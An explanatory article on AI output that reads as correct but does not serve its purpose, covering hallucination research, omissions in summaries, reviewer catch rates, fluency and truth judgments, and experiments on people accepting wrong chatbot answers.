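# How People Catch AI Output That Looks Right but Does Not Do the Job

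## What does it mean for work to look right and be unfit for its purpose?

A language model is an AI system trained on a very large amount of writing to continue or answer text. People use these models to draft reports, summarise documents, write software and analyse figures. Some models also work as agents, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as a browser or a code editor. Most of what models produce is plausible output, meaning that a competent reader going through it at a normal pace would take it to be correct. A reviewer, often the person who typed the request, must still decide whether the work is fit for purpose, meaning good enough for its intended use, and then accept, correct or reject it.

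Researchers at Stanford's Social Media Lab and BetterUp, an online coaching company, use the term "workslop" for office work that passes for good work but "lacks the substance to meaningfully advance a given task", as MacLellan (2025) reported in Fortune. By this definition, a memo with no false sentences can still be workslop if it does not help its recipient make progress on the task.

### Why plausible wording comes easily

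In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of existing text. They then shape it into a helpful assistant, partly through preference training, which rewards the answers that raters prefer. The model writes by repeatedly adding a likely next word. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* explains that the model predicts plausible continuations and does not retrieve verified facts, though developers can add a search tool that does.

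Good wording is easy for a model to learn because grammar, spelling and politeness follow patterns that recur in document after document. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only if the training text contains it often enough, and the 364 wrong dates make equally good sentences. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves a theorem about such errors. (A "hallucination" is a plausible falsehood that a model states with confidence.) Any model that generates statements can also be used to sort valid statements from invalid ones, and the theorem shows that its rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate at sorting, give or take some correction terms. When nothing in the data distinguishes the true date from the others, the model sorts badly and therefore often generates false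 dates.

In a simplified setting, the lower bound on the model's error rate is roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the expected share of wrong answers about birthdays is at least a fifth. The model makes few errors on country capitals because they appear so often. The bound holds even if the training text contains no errors, but it applies to the model right after pretraining. Later training, search tools and consistency checks all lower the error rate.

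Missing knowledge is only part of the explanation. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact to each that ruled out one of them. With little reasoning allowed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a wrong answer 23.9% of the time. In about 61% of those cases, it answered correctly when the researchers asked about the relevant facts separately. Allowing more reasoning cut the error rate to 6.2%. Putting both scientists' profiles in the prompt cut it to 0.17%, even with little reasoning. Hu and colleagues think that a more familiar association overrides the decisive fact. The results fit that explanation, but the researchers could not inspect the companies' training data to confirm it.

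### Three kinds of failure

The simplest failure is a false statement. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama gave three different titles, from three different universities, dated 2002, 2005 and 2007. All three titles were wrong, as were the dates, since the dissertation is from 2001. Comparing the answers reveals the problem, but a user normally sees only one, and each title looks plausible for a computer science thesis. The court citations that chatbots have invented for lawyers are the same kind of failure. A reviewer can catch a false statement by checking it against a record, if a record exists and the reviewer looks for it.

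A model can also give a correct answer to the wrong question. Hu and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, but the car has to be there to be washed. Checking the distance would not reveal the mistake. The researchers built a set of 500 everyday choices with similar traps. In one, an employee has a toll receipt. Payroll only scans receipts, but the toll agency requires the original for a refund, so payroll should get a copy. The prompt included all the information needed to work this out, but a model still answered that payroll should get the original. Error rates across the set ranged from 3.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 36.4% for DeepSeek V3.2, with GPT-5.2 at 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 16.2%. Newer models have since replaced these, and because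 the questions were designed as traps, the rates don't measure how often models make this mistake in ordinary use.

In the last kind of failure, which is older than AI, work can meet its written specification in every detail and still not meet the need. Boehm (1979), in *Software Engineering*, describes an order-processing system whose programmers did a beautiful job of structured programming. But they had not put enough effort into working out what the system as a whole should do, and it turned out slower, more error-prone and more frustrating than the clumsy manual procedure it replaced. The fault here is in the specification, so a programmer or language model that follows it exactly will reproduce the fault.

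### Verification and validation

Engineers use "verification" for checking that a product was built as specified and "validation" for checking that the right product was specified. Textbooks usually credit Barry Boehm, the author of the order-processing story, with the short version, from a 1984 article: "Am I building the product right?" and "Am I building the right product?" The National Academies' *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) notes that "verification" comes from the Latin for truth and "validation" from the Latin for being worth something, and adds that practitioners no longer tried to keep the two activities apart.

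In practice they drift apart easily. UC Irvine's *Requirements Verification and Validation* (2010), a set of lecture slides, offers a sample requirement for a train: the doors shall open when the train is stopped. The success criterion is that once ground speed equals zero, the doors open. A program could pass that test every time and open the doors in a tunnel, whenever a red signal halts the train between stations. The slides do not present this as a cautionary tale. It is just an ordinary requirement, with the ordinary amount left out. (The formal definition of validation on the same slides, also taken from Boehm's article, asks only whether the finished software complies with its requirements, which would not catch the problem either. Boehm's informal question would.)

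A request to a language model is also a specification, usually a much less detailed one than an engineer would write. A two-line request leaves out most of what the user needs. The model fills in the rest with whatever is usual, while a colleague would draw on knowledge of the firm and the occasion, or ask.

The success criterion for the train doors is an example of a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. Test suites, user ratings and polished formatting are also proxies. Proxies are unavoidable because "useful to the person who asked" is hard to measure directly, but they can rank things in the wrong order. Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions on which developers often report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined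 to answer many and made far fewer errors. Accuracy ranks o4-mini slightly ahead, even though GPT-5-mini is the better choice for a user who intends to act on the answers.

Dan Klein, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of an AI company, calls language models "plausibility engines" in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*. He says their makers optimise for qualities such as speed, user satisfaction and task completion. These are worth having, but a false answer can score well on all of them.

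### A contract summary

Suppose a manager must decide whether to sign a 40-page contract with a supplier. She asks a language model for a one-page summary. The summary gives the price, the three-year term, the promised response times and the cap on liability. An assistant checks each sentence against the contract and finds them all accurate. But the summary leaves out clause 31, which forbids the company to buy the same service from anyone else during the term. The manager was counting on keeping her present supplier as a backup, so she would not have signed if she had known about the clause.

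The page is decent work judged against the manager's request, which was for a one-page summary of the contract. It fails because she plans to keep a second supplier, which she did not mention and which appears nowhere in the contract. An accountant could safely use the same page to schedule the payments, so whether it is fit depends on the purpose. If the manager had written that she wanted to know whether to sign and that she meant to keep a second supplier, the same page would have answered the wrong question.

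The assistant checked diligently but could not have found the problem, because, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) points out, an omitted fact leaves nothing in the output to verify. Methods that test whether the source supports each claim will therefore pass an incomplete summary. *COVERAGE-TRACE* instead takes a particular fact and estimates whether the summary depends on that fact being in the source. On 80 matched pairs of summaries, it scored between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But someone has to specify the fact first, and the manager did not know that one was missing.

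*OmitEHR* (2026), a system for finding gaps in summaries of hospital records, separately judges whether a sentence in the source is salient, meaning that it belongs in the summary, and whether the summary covers it. It learns salience from clinicians' past summaries, which is reasonable where readers tend to need the same things. A system could learn from past contract summaries that exclusivity clauses generally matter, but it could not learn about the backup supplier from them.

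Real summaries go wrong in this way. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026) describes a model's summary of an earnings call by Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer. Management had said that it could not put a figure on Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield, until the government settled the design and budget. It had also warned that older helicopter and missile programmes might still cause trouble. The summary named munitions and Golden Dome as the main new upside and left out the warning. Another model, acting as the investor, made a neutral decision when given the full source and a "bull" decision when given the summary. This is a single case, the reader was a model, and the summary contained both overstatement and omission.

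Legal experts working on *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of AI in Korean judicial work, rejected a summary that stated a court's core holding correctly but left out the lower court's reasoning and the Supreme Court's rebuttal, which a lawyer would need. A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted the same summary. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), all ten experts who assessed a system's answers about research papers raised, unprompted, some form of incompleteness. Some omissions left an answer plausible but useless in practice. For instance, when asked about the main limitations of a method, the system discussed computational efficiency but missed the paper's central point, that the number of combinations grows exponentially.

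### Three rates

A reviewer acts as a filter, and three numbers describe what gets through:

- The error base rate, p, is the share of all outputs reaching the reviewer that are bad.
- The catch rate, c, is the share of bad outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects.
- The false-rejection rate, f, is the share of good outputs that the reviewer wrongly rejects.

"Bad" here means unfit for the purpose at hand, so the contract summary counts as bad on the manager's desk and good on the accountant's. For simplicity, assume that the reviewer rejects whatever bad work he catches and does not repair it. The share of accepted work that is bad is then

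p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The numerator is the bad work that the reviewer passes, and the denominator is that bad work plus the good work that the reviewer passes. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) multiplies the same numerator by the number of outputs to count the errors that an institution fails to detect.

The table uses a hypothetical set of 100 outputs, 20 of them bad, and a reviewer who wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. It also shows the results if the reviewer checks nothing or rejects everything.

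| Reviewer | Bad work accepted | Good work accepted | Share of accepted work that is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Catches 20% | 16 | 76 | 17% |
| Catches 80% | 4 | 76 | 5% |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | undefined |

The reviewer who catches 20% of the bad work is hardly better than no reviewer. Review lowers the share of bad work only if the catch rate exceeds the false-rejection rate. Someone who rejects one output in five at random leaves that share unchanged.

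The base rate of bad outputs matters as much as the reviewer's skill. If the strong reviewer checks 200 outputs and half are bad, he accepts 115, of which 20, or 17%, are bad. That is no better than the weak reviewer's result on a batch with a smaller share of bad outputs. A reviewer also can't infer the base rate from his own rejections. The one who catches 20% of bad outputs rejects eight of every hundred outputs he sees, four bad and four good, and may well conclude that the model is wrong 8% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. Naito makes the same observation about institutions, which can respond only to the errors they detect. Measuring a catch rate requires another way of knowing which outputs were bad.

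Rejecting everything catches every bad output, but it also throws away 80 good ones. The formula then has no defined value, because it divides by the number of accepted outputs, which is zero. Kalai and colleagues similarly note that a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors but fails at modelling language.

How strict a reviewer should be depends on how much harm mistakes do. Kalai and colleagues contrast an invented expansion of an acronym, which may do little harm, with an invented capacity limit for a lift. Suppose each good output is worth one unit to the user and each bad one that gets through does L units of harm. The strong reviewer's batch is then worth 76 − 4L, which is positive as long as L is below 19, while the weak reviewer's is worth 76 − 16L, which is positive only if L is below 4.75. With a lift, the harm could easily exceed either limit, and then it is better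 to throw out the whole batch and get the figures from an engineer.

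## Why does fluent writing pass for correct writing?

Psychologists call the ease of taking in a text "processing fluency". Many of them think people use this sense of ease, mostly without noticing, when they judge whether something is true. People also trust clear writing more deliberately, because a colleague who could write a clear, well-organised report on pumps usually knew something about pumps. A language model writes clearly whether or not it has the facts right, so both the sense of ease and the inference that the writer knows the subject are less reliable than they used to be.

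### Ease, familiarity and truth

*Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* sets out the usual explanation, which is that readers notice how easy a claim is to read more than they notice why. Sometimes the reason bears on truth, since a coherent argument is easier to follow than a muddled one. At other times it is irrelevant, such as having seen the same sentence last week. Easy text feels familiar and familiar claims seem true, so readers may believe a claim because its typeface made it easy to read.

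In the classic experiment, reported in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) gave people 60 plausible statements on politics, sports, the arts and other subjects, and asked how sure they were that each one was true or false. Few college students would have known the answers. Bernstein (2005) gives the example "the thigh bone is the longest bone in the human body". Participants did the ratings three times, two weeks apart, and some of the statements were repeated each time. Truth ratings rose for the repeated statements, both true and false, but did not change for statements that appeared only once. Bernstein points out that Hasher and colleagues did not mention fluency, which later researchers used to explain the result.

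Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect, and it is well established but modest. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they estimated that repetition raises truth ratings by 0.37 standard deviations. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random repeated statement would be rated higher than a random new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. Neither relevant knowledge nor payment for accuracy reliably protects people. However, repetition does not reliably make wildly implausible claims more believable, and asking people to judge a statement's accuracy when they first see it weakens the effect.

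People also tend to believe a statement more the more often they see it. Hassan and Barber (2021) found this in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, where they showed people trivia statements up to 27 times. A reviewer who sees the same figure in an AI's draft, summary and slides may therefore come to believe it without checking it.

Repetition is an imperfect test of the fluency explanation, however, because it leaves a memory of the statement as well as making it easier to read. Ye and colleagues describe a rival account, the referential theory, in which repeating a statement strengthens the links between its concepts in memory, and the resulting coherence makes the statement seem true. The two accounts can both be right. To test the effect of ease alone, an experimenter has to change something about a statement that carries no information.

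In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested whether people are more likely to believe statements in colours that are easier to read. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements, such as "Osorno is in Chile", on a white screen. Some were in blue or red, which are easy to read on white, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder. Participants judged the easier statements true more often than chance and the harder ones true at about the chance rate. The effect was only about 0.13 standard deviations, roughly a third of the effect of repetition, and it may not be real. In *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, Aktepe and Heck (2025) ran two online studies with high and low colour contrast. People read the high-contrast statements faster but did not believe them more. After pooling their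 data with earlier studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the contrast effect may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

There is strong evidence that repetition increases belief, but only weak evidence that making text easier to see does. AI prose is easy to read because its phrasing is familiar and its structure is orderly. That kind of ease is closer to repetition than to ink colour, but the trivia experiments do not measure how much it increases belief.

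People seem to learn to associate ease with truth, so the association is less of a blind reflex than the word "illusory" suggests. *Reversing the Truth Effect* reports an experiment in which participants were trained on statements where the easy ones tended to be false. Afterwards, they were more likely to believe the harder statements, reversing the usual effect. Participants who had learned to distrust high-contrast text also distrusted statements they had seen before. If people do learn this link, relying on ease is sensible when the easy statements they read are mostly true, but it misleads them when that changes.

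### Good prose as evidence of work

A manager who trusts a well-written report because its author evidently took trouble over it is drawing an inference that was often sound among human writers. Economists call this kind of evidence a costly signal, following Michael Spence's work in 1973. Anyone can improve their chances by putting in more effort, but effort comes more easily to able people, so on average they put in more of it. An employer who sees only the result can then infer something about ability from it, as long as the result is harder to produce for people who don't know what they are doing.

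An example with invented numbers shows how much writing quality can help a manager identify bad reports. Suppose that 20% of the reports she receives are bad, and that 90% of the good reports are well written but only 30% of the bad ones are. If she rejects every badly written report and checks nothing else, she catches 70% of the bad reports and wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones. The share of bad reports among those she accepts falls to just under 8%. If a language model then polishes every report, so that 98% of both the good and the bad ones are well written, the same rule catches only 2% of the bad reports, and the share of bad reports among those she accepts returns to 20%.

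On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs and workers apply with a written proposal and a price. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured how closely each proposal for a coding job fitted the job description. Before language models came into wide use, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when bids in the sample ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because better-tailored proposals tended to be the ones workers had spent more time on, and that effort predicted whether they would complete the job. Once these models were widely used, tailoring stopped predicting completion. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less time.

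Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market with no written signals, using estimates from the earlier period. In the simulation, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the effect of the AI tool itself, using about five million cover letters from the same site. After the tool launched in April 2023, the correlation between how well a letter was tailored and whether the employer replied fell by 52%. The tool wrote only 16.8% of the letters, but the correlation fell for the others too. Employers could not tell them apart, so a worker who still spent an hour on a letter got less credit for it. Employers turned instead to workers' reputation scores on the site, which are harder to fake and favour established workers.

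The employers adjusted within a month, and those who had recently hired for similar work adjusted most. Readers can apparently stop trusting polished writing when they have reason to. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or in the share of jobs completed, though they call this result preliminary. The losses in Galdin and Silbert's simulation had therefore not appeared in the eight months of data. GPT-4 came out a month before the tool, which makes the tool's own effect harder to isolate.

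*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar break in 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. The study measured the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among recent papers with no sign of AI help, but with a worse chance among papers that appeared to have had AI help. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference followed the same pattern.

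Complex writing used to go with success because it was a sign of expertise, or at least of care. Ease of reading can't explain the link, since complex writing is harder to read. Kusumegi and colleagues could not show that AI caused the link to reverse. They detected AI use from abstracts alone, which is error-prone, and publication is only a proxy for quality. Their data end in June 2024, and the pattern may be different with later models.

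### Explanations and length

Chatbots usually give reasons with their answers, which should make the answers easier to check, because a bad reason might expose a bad conclusion. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how well this works in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They showed 301 participants questions with a model's answers and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right.

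The researchers scored how well people told right answers from wrong ones on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities, which participants never saw, scored 0.75 to 0.78. In a further experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanation (and how sure the model sounded, which also mattered). Long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and short ones 34, while a third version gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, with no reasons. People were more confident in an answer with a short explanation than in one with no reasons, and more confident still with a long one. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an average score of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for no reasons.

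It is less clear why length persuades. Readers might take it as a sign of effort, or the repetition in longer explanations might persuade them. One of GPT-3.5's explanations, for example, gives the answer in both its first and last sentences. The participants also had few of the other ways an expert would have to judge an answer. When they overrode the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

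In Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, the explanations did help on average. Eighty online workers judged whether claims were true, using claims that other people had written to be deceptive. Unaided, they were right 59% of the time. With an explanation from ChatGPT they were right 74% of the time, and with ten passages from Wikipedia 73%. Reading the passages took two and a half times as long. But the average conceals a large difference:

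| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |

Because each claim was either true or false, these figures can be used to calculate how often readers caught ChatGPT's errors and rejected its correct verdicts. ChatGPT was wrong on 22% of the claims. Readers caught 35% of its wrong verdicts and rejected 13% of its right ones, so about 17% of the verdicts they accepted were wrong. Someone who accepted every verdict without reading the explanation would have been right 78% of the time, more often than the average participant.

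Participants spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones. When asked for their reasons, many said that the explanation looked convincing, especially where it quoted a source, or that they trusted ChatGPT because they knew nothing about the subject. Those who did catch a wrong explanation most often noticed that it contradicted itself. One claim was that Charles Evans Hughes, an American judge, had died in Massachusetts and been buried in New York. ChatGPT called this false, then said he had died in Massachusetts and been buried in the Bronx. A reader can see the contradiction without knowing anything about Hughes. The model was from 2023, and one that wrote better would make the same mistake without contradicting itself.

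Si and colleagues also showed ChatGPT's arguments for and against each claim side by side. Accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on the claims where the single explanation had been wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on the others. The model could write equally readable arguments for either side. It wrote that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins when asked to support that false claim, but correctly put him fifth when asked to refute it.

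Even an explanation with no prose can lead people to accept a wrong answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) describes experiments, with about 100 people in each condition, in which people judged whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative with an AI's help. The explanations were just highlighted words in the review. For a harder task, law school admission questions, a researcher wrote a short argument for every option, right or wrong, in a uniform tone. On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 88% for those who also saw an explanation. On both the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's choice made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. People agreed with the AI more when they saw an explanation, seemingly in part just because there was one, and agreeing more helps only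 when the AI is right.

These experiments asked for a single verdict, whereas in *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) three evaluators assessed longer answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and LeChat on separate criteria, such as correctness, relevance and depth. Two analysts then reviewed the assessments. All of them were academics on the research team. The evaluators kept merging the criteria into one general impression. They tended to reward long answers with many references, even when the references were poor, and one evaluator marked down a clear and complete answer as "too brief". They seldom objected to irrelevant material. When a prompt asked for a cherry blossom trip to Japan in mid-May, LeChat suggested three blossom festivals that would already be over, and mentioned only at the end that the trees have usually finished flowering by then.

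In the last round, the team asked about things that did not exist. Gemini correctly stated that there was no UNESCO charter on AI education, then listed changes the charter had supposedly made. None of the three evaluators reported the contradiction, although they had been told to look for errors. However, the sample was very small, and the evaluators did not see the same mistakes in clumsy prose for comparison. The study can therefore show that they missed errors in fluent answers, but not that fluency was the reason.

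In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, defines what he and his colleagues call "epistemia" as the situation where "the simulation of knowledge becomes indistinguishable, to the observer, from knowledge itself". He compares a language model to a doctor who has read millions of patient reports but never seen a body. The doctor's explanations might sound perfect, but patients would still want to know that the doctor had only read about bodies.

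The word is useful for describing the reader's mistake, but Quattrociocchi's evidence is mostly about how models arrive at their judgments. In one experiment, 50 people and six models rated the credibility of news sources. The models often reached similar ratings to the people, but he found that their justifications were based on patterns in language, while the people's were based on facts and experience. He also argues that a model can tell a reliable claim from an unreliable one only by analogy to earlier text. That may be true, but the analogies contain useful information. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones considerably better than human readers did, but the models didn't include that information in their ordinary prose.

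### How much does fluency explain?

A hard-to-read font does not help people solve trick maths problems, the kind with a tempting wrong answer. It should help if easy reading makes people careless, and a well-known experiment with 40 people seemed to show that it did. But *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect. The more than 7,000 people involved solved an average of 1.43 problems out of 3 with the easy font and 1.42 with the hard one, according to the Learning Scientists' *The Elusive Effect of Font Disfluency on Problem Solving* (2016). The hard font's only effect was to slow people down slightly.

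This counts against the idea that people stop thinking carefully when text is easy to read and start again when it is difficult. There is therefore little reason to expect that people would scrutinize AI output better if it were harder to read. The illusory truth effect is not refuted, since it concerns what people believe and not how well they reason.

In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) gave people advice from language models on everyday moral dilemmas. In one of their three studies, the model gave good reasons for its recommendation, no reasons, or obviously absurd ones. Advice with good reasons persuaded people no more than advice with none, and absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. So people do take in what the reasons say, at least enough to notice nonsense. Another of the studies varied the model's past performance, which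 made no difference to how persuasive the model was.

That is hard to reconcile with the finding by Steyvers and colleagues that even a short explanation raises confidence. The type of question may explain the difference. Most people have their own views about a quarrel with a neighbour, but few can answer a physics question outside their field, and people without a view have more use for a stranger's reasons. The effect of explanations may also be less general than the earlier experiments suggested.

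Landes and colleagues think that people judge each response separately, by a rule like "this advice seems good enough". That would explain much of the other evidence. Repetition does little to make wildly implausible claims more believable, and when readers in Si's experiment rejected a wrong explanation, the reason they gave most often was that it contradicted itself. On this view, people accept fluent text mainly because they notice nothing absurd or incoherent in it, not because the fluency persuades them. None of these experiments tested this directly by giving readers the same wrong answer in good prose and in bad. But a reader who follows such a rule would have no reason to question a contract summary in which every sentence is accurate and one crucial clause is missing.

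## How often do people accept wrong answers from an AI?

Researchers usually measure how often people accept wrong answers by planting the errors themselves, so they know which answers people should have rejected. In such experiments with chatbots, most people who consulted the AI accepted its mistakes, in some conditions about four times out of five. Psychologists found much the same in airline pilots in the 1990s.

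### Automation bias

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots use automated instruments and described "automation bias", the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, or to stop looking once the machine has given one. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) describes it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to commission errors, in which a pilot follows a wrong instruction from the machine, and omission errors, in which a pilot misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

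Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a trial in which pilots flew simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. While the pilots prepared, the experimenters reminded them that five other indicators could show whether an engine was on fire. When the alert system then gave a false fire warning, virtually all of them made a commission error by shutting down the engine.

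When Mosier and colleagues asked pilots in the 1998 study to explain their decisions, the pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. People's own reports may therefore overstate how much they checked. The researchers tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people.

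Adding a second person did not help either. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow a wrong instruction or miss a problem that the machine had not flagged.

### Puzzles with an unreliable chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people's first thought is that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a chatbot, GPT-4o, as much as they liked. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

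The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. Those without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. They opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its wrong answers 79.8% of the time, a catch rate of about 20%, and its right answers 92.7% of the time, a false-rejection rate of about 7%.

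The 79.8% figure overstates the harm because many people would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure, but that 14-point drop is averaged over all the puzzles, including those where people never opened the chatbot. If the chatbot made a difference only when people opened it, wrong advice lowered their accuracy on those puzzles by about 27 points. In that case, out of every 100 times people got a wrong answer from the chatbot, they followed it about 80 times, and in roughly 27 of those they would otherwise have solved the puzzle.

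People with access to the chatbot also rated their confidence higher, at 77% on average, compared with 65% for people without it. Participants got no feedback on how they were doing, and getting more wrong answers from the chatbot did not significantly reduce their confidence.

Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a tool as part of one's own reasoning, such as doing a sum on a calculator. Across the three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time. Shaw and Nave count all of these cases as surrender, but the experiments recorded what people answered, not how hard they thought. The count would therefore include someone who worked through the puzzle carefully and reached the same wrong answer.

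A second experiment, with 485 people, tested the effect of time pressure. Without a chatbot, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the same limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong, compared with 80.0% and 20.4% without the limit. A correct chatbot therefore more than made up for the lack of time, while a wrong one lowered accuracy more than the time limit did. However, people who chose to use the chatbot may have differed from the rest in other ways.

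The third experiment added pay and feedback. Of 450 people, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out after each puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the group with neither pay nor feedback. They also rejected less of the right advice, 7.8% compared with 12.4%, so they were not just more suspicious of the chatbot.

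Even with pay and feedback, people accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Much of the improvement also seems to have come from trying harder at the puzzles in general. Pay and feedback raised accuracy from 42.4% to 64.2% on a puzzle with no chatbot, and from 30.7% to 45.5% on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong. A wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by about 19 points in the group with pay and feedback, compared with 12 points in the group without them. The experiment does not separate the effect of pay from that of feedback. Immediate feedback also requires someone to know the right answer already, which is rare when people ask a chatbot for help.

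### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Someone who is unsure can also decline to answer, which Shaw and Nave did not measure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments that measured this, with 3,132 people in total. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Few texts mention such details, so the model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got them wrong. People could query the model live in the first experiment, and in the other four they saw answers it had given earlier.

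The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reported that access to AI cut "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3% and correct answers from 27% to 9%. Both falls are in the paper, but they come from different experiments. The 44% is the highest rate of "I don't know" answers in any of the paper's five experiments. In the other four, people whose pay did not depend on accuracy said "I don't know" to between 17% and 36% of the questions without AI, and to between 1% and 6% with it. The fall in correct answers is an average over the last three experiments, also for people whose pay did not depend on accuracy.

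Those three experiments also included groups who earned 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for saying "I don't know". The table gives the results of the second experiment, which had 843 participants. Its paid groups got a reminder of the rule at every question. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

| Group | Correct | "I don't know" | Wrong |
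|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no pay for accuracy | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| AI, no pay for accuracy | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| No AI, pay for accuracy | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI, pay for accuracy | 16% | 8% | 76% |

Under this payment rule, giving an answer makes sense only if it is more likely than not to be right. By these averages, people without AI lost about 3 cents over the six questions and people with AI lost about 36 cents, so both groups would have done better to say "I don't know" every time.

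Pay helped people who had AI, but not very much. In the three experiments, it raised their "I don't know" answers from 1% to 2%, from 2% to 8% and from 1% to 7%. Correct answers rose from 10% to 17%, from 11% to 16% and from 7% to 14%. When people had to ask for the advice, those with money at stake asked less often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that having AI would weaken the effect of pay on "I don't know" answers, but they found no good evidence that it did. Pay had a modest effect whether or not people had AI, and the effect of AI was large even when people were paid. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically beside each question, as it does in many search engines, and the results were similar.

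Some of the effect may come from people copying the AI's answer without believing it, since copying takes less effort than inventing a guess when nothing is at stake. But people also said they believed what they wrote. In one experiment, their average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. Among people who stood to lose money, it was still 73.5 with AI.

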